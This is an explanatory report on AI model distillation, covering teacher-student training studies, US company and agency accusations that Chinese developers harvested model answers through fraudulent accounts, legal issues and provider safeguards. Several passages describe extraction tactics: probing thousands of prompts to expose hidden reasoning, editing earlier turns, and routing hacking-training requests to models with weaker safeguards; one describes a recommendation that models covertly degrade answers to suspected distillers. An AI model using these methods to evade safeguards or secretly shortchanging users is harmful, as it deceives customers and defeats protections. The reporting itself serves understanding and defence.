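| six | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| seven | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Divergence from the teacher | | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Text-only loss if the teacher writes "five" | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Student B's divergence is lower because its probabilities are closer to the teacher's. The text-only loss is the same for both students because it depends only on the probability each gave to "five".

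If the outsider could ask the same question endlessly, the teacher would write "six" a fifth of the time and "seven" a tenth, and the average loss would rank the students correctly. The two methods have the same target, but text provides only one sample of it at a time. Measuring an alternative with a probability of one in a thousand would take thousands of answers, and the outsider rarely sees the same position twice because answers soon diverge.

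### Answers, grades and tasks

The most common use of a teacher's text is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the text-only formula to a large set of questions and answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, posting as natolambert, wrote that these sets usually have around a million prompts and that good prompts are now often harder to get than answers. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

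A teacher can also grade the student's answers in reinforcement learning, where the student writes several answers to one question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the teacher scores four answers 9, 5, 5 and 1 out of 10, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. A grade reveals little about how the teacher would have solved the problem, but it applies to the student's own attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. Lambert doubts that such grading adds much, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use throughout a training run.

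The teacher's answers can also be new tasks with their own tests. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, built such tasks from questions on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum. A model wrote the instructions, software environment, solution and tests one at a time, fitting each part to the ones before it. Another model reviewed the tests for common faults. The team ran the solution inside a container, an isolated copy of the environment, and kept the task only if the solution passed the tests.

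A developer can reuse a task like this thousands of times without querying the teacher model again. The test determines whether an attempt succeeds, so a student model can learn to solve problems that the teacher would fail. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests for training Zhipu's models.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Suppose a teacher model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with "408". A student model that trains on this can learn to link that question with that number. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student gets several easy steps to imitate and can use them on other multiplications.

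Longer reasoning also includes steps where the teacher detects a mistake and tries another approach. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a Meta study, found that the student improved more per example when the examples were difficult and required more varied strategies, though adding random examples also gave steady gains.

This is why providers hide or summarise reasoning traces. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that students trained on commercial frontier models' summaries still gained a meaningful amount of ability. Hiding the reasoning also protects less when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools, because many of those steps are visible as commands. Yang and colleagues trained students on recordings of teachers working in a command-line terminal. Their Qwen3-32B student solved 20.6% of the tasks in the Terminal-Bench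 2.0 test. The score fell to 17.2% when they stopped it learning from the steps where the teacher inspected files it was about to change, but only to 19.1% when they left out an equal number of random steps.

Failed attempts were useful too. A student model trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts did slightly better than one trained on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones.

### The Shanghai experiment of November 2024

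In September 2024, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, and kept the reasoning hidden. Within about ten weeks, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had prompted o1 to write long solutions to olympiad-level maths problems and trained Chinese models on them (Huang, Zou et al., 2024). The team published the work, *O1 Replication Journey*, partly to expose how many other groups were quietly doing the same.

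Their best-known result came from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba maths model with 72 billion parameters. They first trained it on existing solutions that a cheaper OpenAI model had rewritten in more detail, and then on o1's answers. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME, a hard American school maths competition, while o1-preview solved 12.

The student's lead of one problem out of 30 is negligible. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to copy o1, adds that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21. The student had therefore beaten a weaker o1 model than the one that taught it. The published comparison also has no score for the Qwen model before this training, so readers can't tell how much the o1 answers helped.

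The team's other experiment does have a before and after. They chose about 5,000 o1 answers in which the model reflected on its own work, had them translated into Chinese, and ended up with 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Every example was about mathematics, but they tested the model on other things:

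| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions, first set (experts' score out of 100) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| Safety test with the largest change | 92.0% | 86.5% |

The planning scores are rough because they rest on 100 questions and three experts, but the pattern makes sense. The model learned to work through a question and check its work as o1 does, which helped outside mathematics. It learned no new facts, and its longer answers gave it more room to make things up. Sometimes it claimed to search the web and invented the results.

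### How much distillation adds, and from how many examples

Later studies have been much larger. Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for *OpenThoughts* (2025), then trained a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) on 1.2 million worked solutions. Its average score on 12 tests of maths, code and science rose from 24.0% to 55.3%, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 8.0% to 53.3%.

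Earlier versions of the project scored 12.7% on that exam with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000 and 38.7% with about a million. The last 200,000 examples alone can't explain the final jump of almost 15 points, so most of it probably came from better questions and a better choice of teacher.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded agent sessions, which raised its average score on seven tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose from 29.1% to 54.0%. Yang and colleagues trained the same model on only 15,300 recorded sessions and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about sevenfold, to 24.3%.

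Ten or twenty thousand good examples can produce a large gain on one kind of work. That is far fewer than the millions of exchanges that American companies say Chinese developers have collected. Anthropic reports that its own experiments also found significant gains from fewer exchanges than those millions, but it published no figures.

These students started out weak at the tasks, which makes gains look large. Lambert thinks distillation is contributing less to leading models, because more of their final performance now comes from reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

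The highest-scoring model often doesn't produce the best training data. Yang and colleagues gave four models the same tasks, then trained a separate Qwen3-32B student on 8,100 successful recordings from each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, but the student trained on its recordings scored only 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, and its student scored 20.6%, the best of the four students. Claude finished tasks in about half as many turns as DeepSeek, which kept checking files and results along the way and so gave its student more to copy.

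Raoof and colleagues found much the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of their five teachers but produced the weakest student, and the best teacher overall was a compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-4.7. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in pretraining experiments, too, improving the teacher can eventually make a student of fixed size and training budget worse.

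Chinese developers can use DeepSeek and GLM without permission, so losing access to Claude may reduce their training data less than it appears to. But the evidence comes from small student models and may not apply to a student close to the frontier. If only the strongest model can solve a problem, a less restricted but weaker model can't provide a solution to train on.

### What distillation cannot replace

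Distillation improves an existing model, and the result depends heavily on how good that model is. With 100,000 recordings, Raoof and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student averaged 44.8% on the seven agent tests, while their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 27.4%.

In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), student models wrote their own answers and learned from a teacher model's guidance on them. Afterwards they solved more problems at the first attempt, but never more than they could previously solve given many attempts. Most of the gain came from problems they could already sometimes solve. The set of problems a student could solve at all grew clearly in only two cases, so pretraining still largely determined that set.

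Distillation also needs computing power, and the amount varies by stage. Raoof and colleagues spent 160 chip-hours fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples. A machine with eight such chips could do that in under a day. Reinforcement learning on a model of that size took 24 older chips about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 chip-hours. It needs more computing power because the student has to write its own attempts, which another model's text can't replace, according to Interconnects. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need far more for either stage.

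Anthropic concludes that chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. They do limit training on the answers, but the provider's chips generate those answers. A Chinese developer short of chips therefore gets extra computing power with every answer it collects, which Interconnects thinks is a large part of distillation's appeal.

The second stage also depends on the first. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 8-billion-parameter model, it solved 1% of the bug-fixing tasks, because it succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. After they trained it on 10,000 of GLM's recordings, it solved about 24%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 36%. A modest number of teacher examples can therefore matter more than their direct effect on the score suggests.

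Gains can fade, or turn into losses, outside the tasks that the developer sampled. Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one skill at a time. Increasing the training data from 20 million to 80 million tokens helped the chosen skill more than increasing it again to 150 million did, and the damage to other skills grew as they added data. Guha and colleagues' student model, which improved so much elsewhere, fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from a very hard general exam.

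By contrast, Anthropic reports that distillation from a frontier model helped student models towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the examples contained little about either. The findings are compatible if general reasoning habits transfer widely and specific knowledge doesn't, as the Shanghai results also suggest. Without Anthropic's data, outsiders can't check how large the effect is.

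*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), a collection of more than 200,000 recordings of coding work by MiniMax and Qwen models, warns that students probably also inherit their teachers' errors and biases. Huang and colleagues argued that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, but that is true at most of students that only imitate, not of those that go on to practise against tests. Interconnects recalls a period when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to good distillation from Opus.

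### Teacher answers and user records

A developer with its own customers can also train on its usage records, which contain what people asked for, what they corrected and often whether they kept the result. These records and a teacher model's answers make up for each other's weaknesses.

A teacher model can give the student model solutions it couldn't have found itself. In a user record, the developer's own model wrote the answer, so imitating it teaches the model little. The useful parts are the user's request and reaction to the answer. If a user writes "that broke the login page", the developer learns where its model fails, which it can't learn from a teacher's correct answers to questions the developer chose.

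Users' requests are valuable because good tasks are scarce. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of producing tasks, and the resulting student models scored from 0% to 32% at fixing bugs, a wider range than for any other choice they tested. Questions people had written about real computer problems were among the best. However, one good source contained only 997 distinct questions, and recording more sessions on the same questions stopped helping at around 30,000 sessions. Paying customers bring new problems every day. This advantage largely disappears in mathematics, where Guha and colleagues found that questions written by AI worked as well as questions written by people.

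A user's acceptance of an answer is weaker evidence of its quality than a test result. People accept code with hidden faults, abandon good answers when interrupted, and like to be told they are right, so a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter. User records also raise the same privacy problems as resold logs, while a developer's own questions to a teacher model need not. None of the controlled studies above measured how much a model gains from customers' corrections, so the size of this advantage is a matter of judgement.

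Developers can combine real user requests with a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi did this by feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on its responses. Resold Claude logs already contain both. If a developer with many customers loses access to Claude, it still has their requests and corrections and can use an open-weight model to write the answers. A developer with access to Claude but no customers has to invent the tasks.

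## What US companies and agencies say Chinese developers collected, and the response

American companies accuse Chinese developers of collecting far more answers from their models than any of the distillation experiments used. Anthropic's published counts total more than 200 million exchanges, and OpenAI, Google and three US agencies have described similar collection. Most of the evidence comes from the companies making the accusations, and they have published little that an outsider could check.

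### The accusations from February to September 2026

In a memo to the US House committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 a year earlier. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and had used outside routing services to disguise their requests.

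Google reported the same month that it had found more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning, but it did not name the culprit, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Anthropic gave the fullest figures on February 23, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis and operating a computer. MiniMax concentrated on coding with software tools, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer away from those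 subjects.

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The Standard (2026) reported that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks through some 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic published findings on seven Chinese developers, with counts for five. It gave no counts for SenseTime, which bought transcripts, or for MiniMax, which it accused of running a disguised resale service.

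| Developer | When Anthropic disclosed it | Period counted | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million | |
| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
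| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The table adds up to about 206 million exchanges without the June figure and about 235 million with it. The February counts don't overlap with the later ones, because Anthropic published them before any of the later periods began.

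The totals can't be used to rank the developers because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, and at that pace it would have made about 80 million in the three months Anthropic counted for Alibaba, though Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest two weeks. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to divide the traffic among the developers and may have assigned some of it wrongly.

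The two figures for Alibaba also suggest that the collection continued after it was exposed. If the June letter counted everything up to June 5, then at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks, which is more than 2 million a day and over three times the earlier rate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found traffic from May that it had missed when it wrote to the senators, in which case the early figures in the table are too low.

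### How much text 190 million exchanges contain

The five September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic has not published their length, so any estimate in tokens depends on an assumption. At 2,000 tokens each:

190,000,000 × 2,000 = 380,000,000,000

Developers typically pretrain a large model on ten trillion tokens or more, so 380 billion would be less than 4% of its pretraining data. However, 380 billion tokens is a large amount for post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion for DeepSeek R1's.

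The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may be much too low. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 and estimated that the February campaigns had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At those lengths, the September exchanges would hold 1.9 to 4.75 trillion tokens. But when a model works as a coding agent, each request usually repeats most of the conversation so far, so an exchange contains less new text than its full length. The 2,000 figure is probably closer to what a developer could usefully train on.

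The exchanges were also spread unevenly across developers. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the September total, while Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would come to less than a billion tokens on the lower assumption. CNAS argues that the February total, even divided among the three developers, exceeded R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". Split equally, each developer's share would have been roughly 8 to 20 times as large as that set. But DeepSeek's share was 150,000 exchanges, which is smaller than the R1 set even at the longest exchange length Lambert assumed.

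Lambert judged in February that such a small number would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, and guessed that a small team had collected the data without much of the company knowing. The July count for DeepSeek was about 80 times larger and covered only two weeks, so the small-team explanation no longer fits.

Some exchanges were not meant to become training examples. Zhipu had about three million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, and used most of them to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build software for training its models and to research their design. Such an exchange may be more useful to a developer than a fine-tuning example, or much less useful, and Anthropic's counts do not separate these exchanges from those meant as training examples.

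### Chinese developers that forwarded their customers' requests

According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek gave Claude's answers to customers who had asked for a Chinese model. Conversely, some resellers charge for Claude but deliver a cheaper Chinese model.

Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 30,000 requests a day, compared with the average of 250,000 a day that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, so forwarding may have supplied only a small part of what Moonshot collected.

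DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers who were using its models inside other companies' coding programs, such as Claude Code, which a programmer can connect to a rival's model. It then sent Claude Opus the requests from those customers that were most likely to contain real programming work.

Xiaomi saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models, then ran them through Claude to produce better training examples. Unlike Moonshot and DeepSeek, it did not give its customers Claude's answers, so it could not record their reactions to them. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and later extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could reuse. Most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, which is consistent with that suspicion. But companies also run free trials to win customers, and Anthropic published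 no document that shows Xiaomi's intention.

The forwarding put the three developers' customers at risk, because the material included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked the model to analyse footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another Kimi user, an engineer at a large state-owned company, exposed working passwords. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a police case management system in China, and from a technician handling data for a Russian government agency with ties to the defence ministry.

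Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that their data was going to Anthropic, and thinks DeepSeek's customers probably did not know. If the account is accurate, the two companies sent sensitive Chinese government data to an American company whose services Beijing treats as a security risk. Anthropic's investigators evidently read some of these conversations, since they could describe them, so people who chose a Chinese model to keep their work away from American companies may have had it read by one.

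Forwarding also makes some test results harder to trust. Anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own API during these periods may sometimes have been testing Claude. Testers who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves would have avoided the problem.

### How Anthropic identified the developers

Anthropic said it linked each of the February campaigns to a company with "high confidence". It compared internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests and the servers involved, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their platforms. Anthropic said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the accounts it attributed to Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. It found the campaign it attributed to MiniMax while it was still running, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

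The prompts were also evidence, because thousands of accounts sending small variations of one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill, do not look like ordinary customers. Anthropic said in September that one developer tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning, then used the few successful methods in a larger campaign.

Such evidence can show that a company's staff collected answers. It is harder to tell from a provider's own logs whether they trained on the answers and how much difference that made. Anthropic stated that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning in versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen, but did not explain how it knew. Alibaba used Claude to write training software, which may have revealed what the software was for.

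Nobody outside Anthropic can test the 151 million figure, because the company has not published the accounts, sample logs or matching rules behind its attributions. Nor has it explained how it separated exchanges for training from other use, or how often it changed its mind about who was responsible. A developer that knew which clues identified it would remove them, so Anthropic has reason to keep some of this private. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it argued in its February report that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

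Some support for the US claims comes from China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wrote that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

Reuters provided the broadest independent evidence in November. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers described using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, then training smaller Chinese models such as Qwen on the output. Companies had developed software to automate the work and hired specialists to prepare the material. According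 to the documents, the Chinese government also encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for factories.

These documents show that training on the answers of American models is common and that many Chinese researchers feel free to write about it. They are weaker evidence about the big covert campaigns. American academics have also published work in which they used GPT to train a small model, and a government can recommend distillation without recommending fake accounts.

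### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Chinese start-up StepFun. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. They also claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

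In the advisory, the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, StepFun of spreading its requests over a pool of employees' accounts, and Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 to make Qwen better at customer service. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies also accused MiniMax of trying to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

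The agencies did not publish the intelligence behind these statements. Some of what they described had already appeared in Anthropic's reports, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so their statements do not independently confirm it. The agencies had access to secret sources that might confirm the rest, but readers cannot check them.

Two of the agencies' claims are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies said DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, among other models, in a campaign that fed the training of V3 and R1. But V3 and R1 came out before both American models, which could have helped only with later updates. The agencies also accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, posting as natolambert, thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter. Anthropic released it only in June 2026 and had to switch it off for much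 of that month, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot may still have used some of Fable's answers in the final weeks of training, but Anthropic, which would know best, named only Opus in its own account of Moonshot's campaign.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of coordination by Beijing.

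### What the accused and Beijing reply

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba rejects Anthropic's accusation. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, Feng reported. That statement leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges.

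The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials were less absolute in private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but committed to nothing concrete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

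Critics outside China accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because those companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often against website owners' wishes, and face copyright lawsuits over it. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replied that an American company that infringes a copyright can be sued in an American court, whereas the Chinese developers used false accounts and are largely beyond a court's reach. It also argued that the government's interest in keeping capabilities from the Chinese military does not depend on whether the American companies behaved well.

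The security argument holds whatever the companies did, but Anthropic's complaint about fairness is weaker. Model providers' terms have long forbidden customers to train competing models, and Lambert noted that academics and small developers in the US broke these rules and no provider took action against them. The complaint is therefore stronger about the fake accounts and stolen cards than about the training itself.

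### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

Distillation is legal. OpenAI sells tools for it, and American labs routinely use their large models to train smaller ones. Training a competing model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms if the developer accepted them, but it is not in itself a crime.

The way a developer got the answers may be illegal. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials could count as wire fraud, and as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Selling such credentials may be a crime in many countries. The case is clearest when resellers pay with stolen cards or use access keys stolen from companies, as Anthropic says they often do. But prosecutors would probably have to prove that the developer behind the requests knew what the reseller had done.

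A charge of stealing trade secrets is more doubtful. Whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is untested, according to Just Security, and a company that sells answers to millions of customers will struggle to argue that they are secret. The model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because the provider deliberately conceals it. In either case, American prosecutors could indict people in China but would be unlikely to bring them to trial.

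Private lawsuits face similar limits. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case to show how widely such operators are scattered.

Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms, which suggests that it was not already one.

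### Safeguards on the answers

Providers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning to make the answers less useful for training. Google at first let users see Gemini's reasoning, then quickly hid it, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation.

Chinese developers kept looking for ways to recover the full text of Claude's reasoning, so Anthropic added a feature called preserved thinking with Fable 5.1. New API accounts cannot alter the earlier parts of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning depends, because editing them was a common way to get it to reveal that reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also separated its models from one another, so that developers cannot use an older model to access a newer one's work. The limit on editing may slightly inconvenience honest developers, since some programs edit old messages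 to shorten long sessions and reduce their cost.

Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, then blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It tries to identify suspicious accounts run by the same organisation and close them together, because banning them one at a time does little. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. CNAS found a large reseller that lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

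OpenAI has disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that blocking such attempts would affect some Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power would, because minor releases depend mostly on post-training.

The three agencies also made a more troubling recommendation, that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, for example by reasoning less deeply, without telling the account holder. The secrecy is meant to keep distillers from switching accounts. But The Next Web pointed out that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Even an accurate detector flags many honest accounts. A user who loses an account by mistake can at least appeal. The agencies recommended telling safety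 researchers about such changes, but a company would first have to know which of its heavy users are researchers.

### Zhipu's switch to weaker safeguards

Anthropic gave Fable stronger protections against misuse for hacking than its other models had. Before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers tried to use Fable to train their own model in hacking. They built practice challenges from public databases of software flaws and needed a strong model to solve them.

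Zhipu gave up on Fable after its safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American lab, which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. The other lab's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its solutions.

The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu switched models and still collected answers. A developer can send its requests to whichever strong model is least protected, so a provider that sees fewer attacks on its best model cannot conclude that attacks have fallen overall. The switch may not have hurt Zhipu much, since training on the strongest model's answers often doesn't give the best results. It would have hurt more if Fable could solve challenges that no other model could.

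Anthropic is the only source for this episode, which reflects well on Fable but less well on the company's decision to keep selling Opus 4.6 with weaker protection. A provider could apply its newest safeguards to every model it sells, but it would also refuse more of the legitimate security work that customers use the older models for.

### Why companies share so little about attackers

Zhipu's second choice might also have failed if Anthropic had been able to warn the other lab quickly. When a developer spreads its requests across Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's cloud, each company sees only part of the campaign. Three obstacles keep those companies from combining what they see.

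Competition law is one obstacle to cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they belong to. Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar concern in 2014 by stating that sharing technical information about cyberattacks should not normally be an antitrust problem. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for an equivalent statement on distillation.

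Privacy law is another obstacle to sharing suspicious prompts, because the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers' messages. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own property, but nobody has settled whether that covers a shared database of such prompts. CNAS proposes that companies exchange coded fingerprints of the prompts, as social media companies do with terrorist videos, so that two providers could find a match without reading each other's customers' text.

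Cloud contracts also make distillation harder to detect. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with the companies that make the models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon wants that promise, but it also prevents Anthropic from noticing a distiller on the same platform. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests from one customer to many models, create a similar problem because the model's provider may see only the router's account. CNAS wants these services to join the industry's information sharing, and thinks their dependence on American models gives them a reason to.

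### The White House memo, threatened sanctions and pending bills

In the memo of April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, promised to tell American companies who was distilling their models and how. He also promised to help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo named no companies, Defense One (2026) reported, but the State Department asked diplomats in a cable to raise concerns about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

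Uren found it almost funny that the administration had committed only to exploring measures. Anthropic complained in its June letter that Alibaba's campaign came within weeks of the memo, and asked the government to penalise such behaviour. It pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States, which makes it easier to punish than a small reseller.

On July 23 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation crossed into theft. By mid-October, according to Zhou, Washington had not added any company to the list for distillation. An interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decision. The administration was trying not to escalate tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off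 blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026).

Listing a company might achieve less than the threat suggests, because it may not stop American companies from answering that company's requests. Zhipu had been listed for well over a year when Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges from it in 17 days.

CNAS and Just Security therefore both recommend a presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The order could bar American companies from providing AI services to a named developer, and full sanctions could follow if the developer continued. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and offering to ease the pressure if a lab stopped. It concedes that China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, which the United States has few other sources for. American firms that have built products on Chinese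 open-weight models might also face legal problems.

In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would give the administration 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that have extracted capabilities from American models and those who ran the fake accounts for them. The government would publish the names. Officials would have to vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions but would not have to. Just Security defends that discretion because the option to withhold sanctions gives the president bargaining power. Sceptics can fairly cite DeepSeek's unpublished listing as an example of how the government uses such discretion.

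The investigation may be the bill's most useful part, because officials would have to report on the methods used and on how much each lab depends on distillation. So far, information about that dependence comes mainly from claims by the companies whose models' answers were collected. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and Just Security thought its supporters might attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

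## Users turned away: the data and revenue that go to other developers

A programmer in Shenzhen who loses access to Claude still has code to write. If she pays Zhipu for GLM instead, Zhipu gets her money and a record of her work, and Anthropic gets neither. Critics of the restrictions think this happens often enough to help Chinese developers catch up. Their argument needs four claims to hold:

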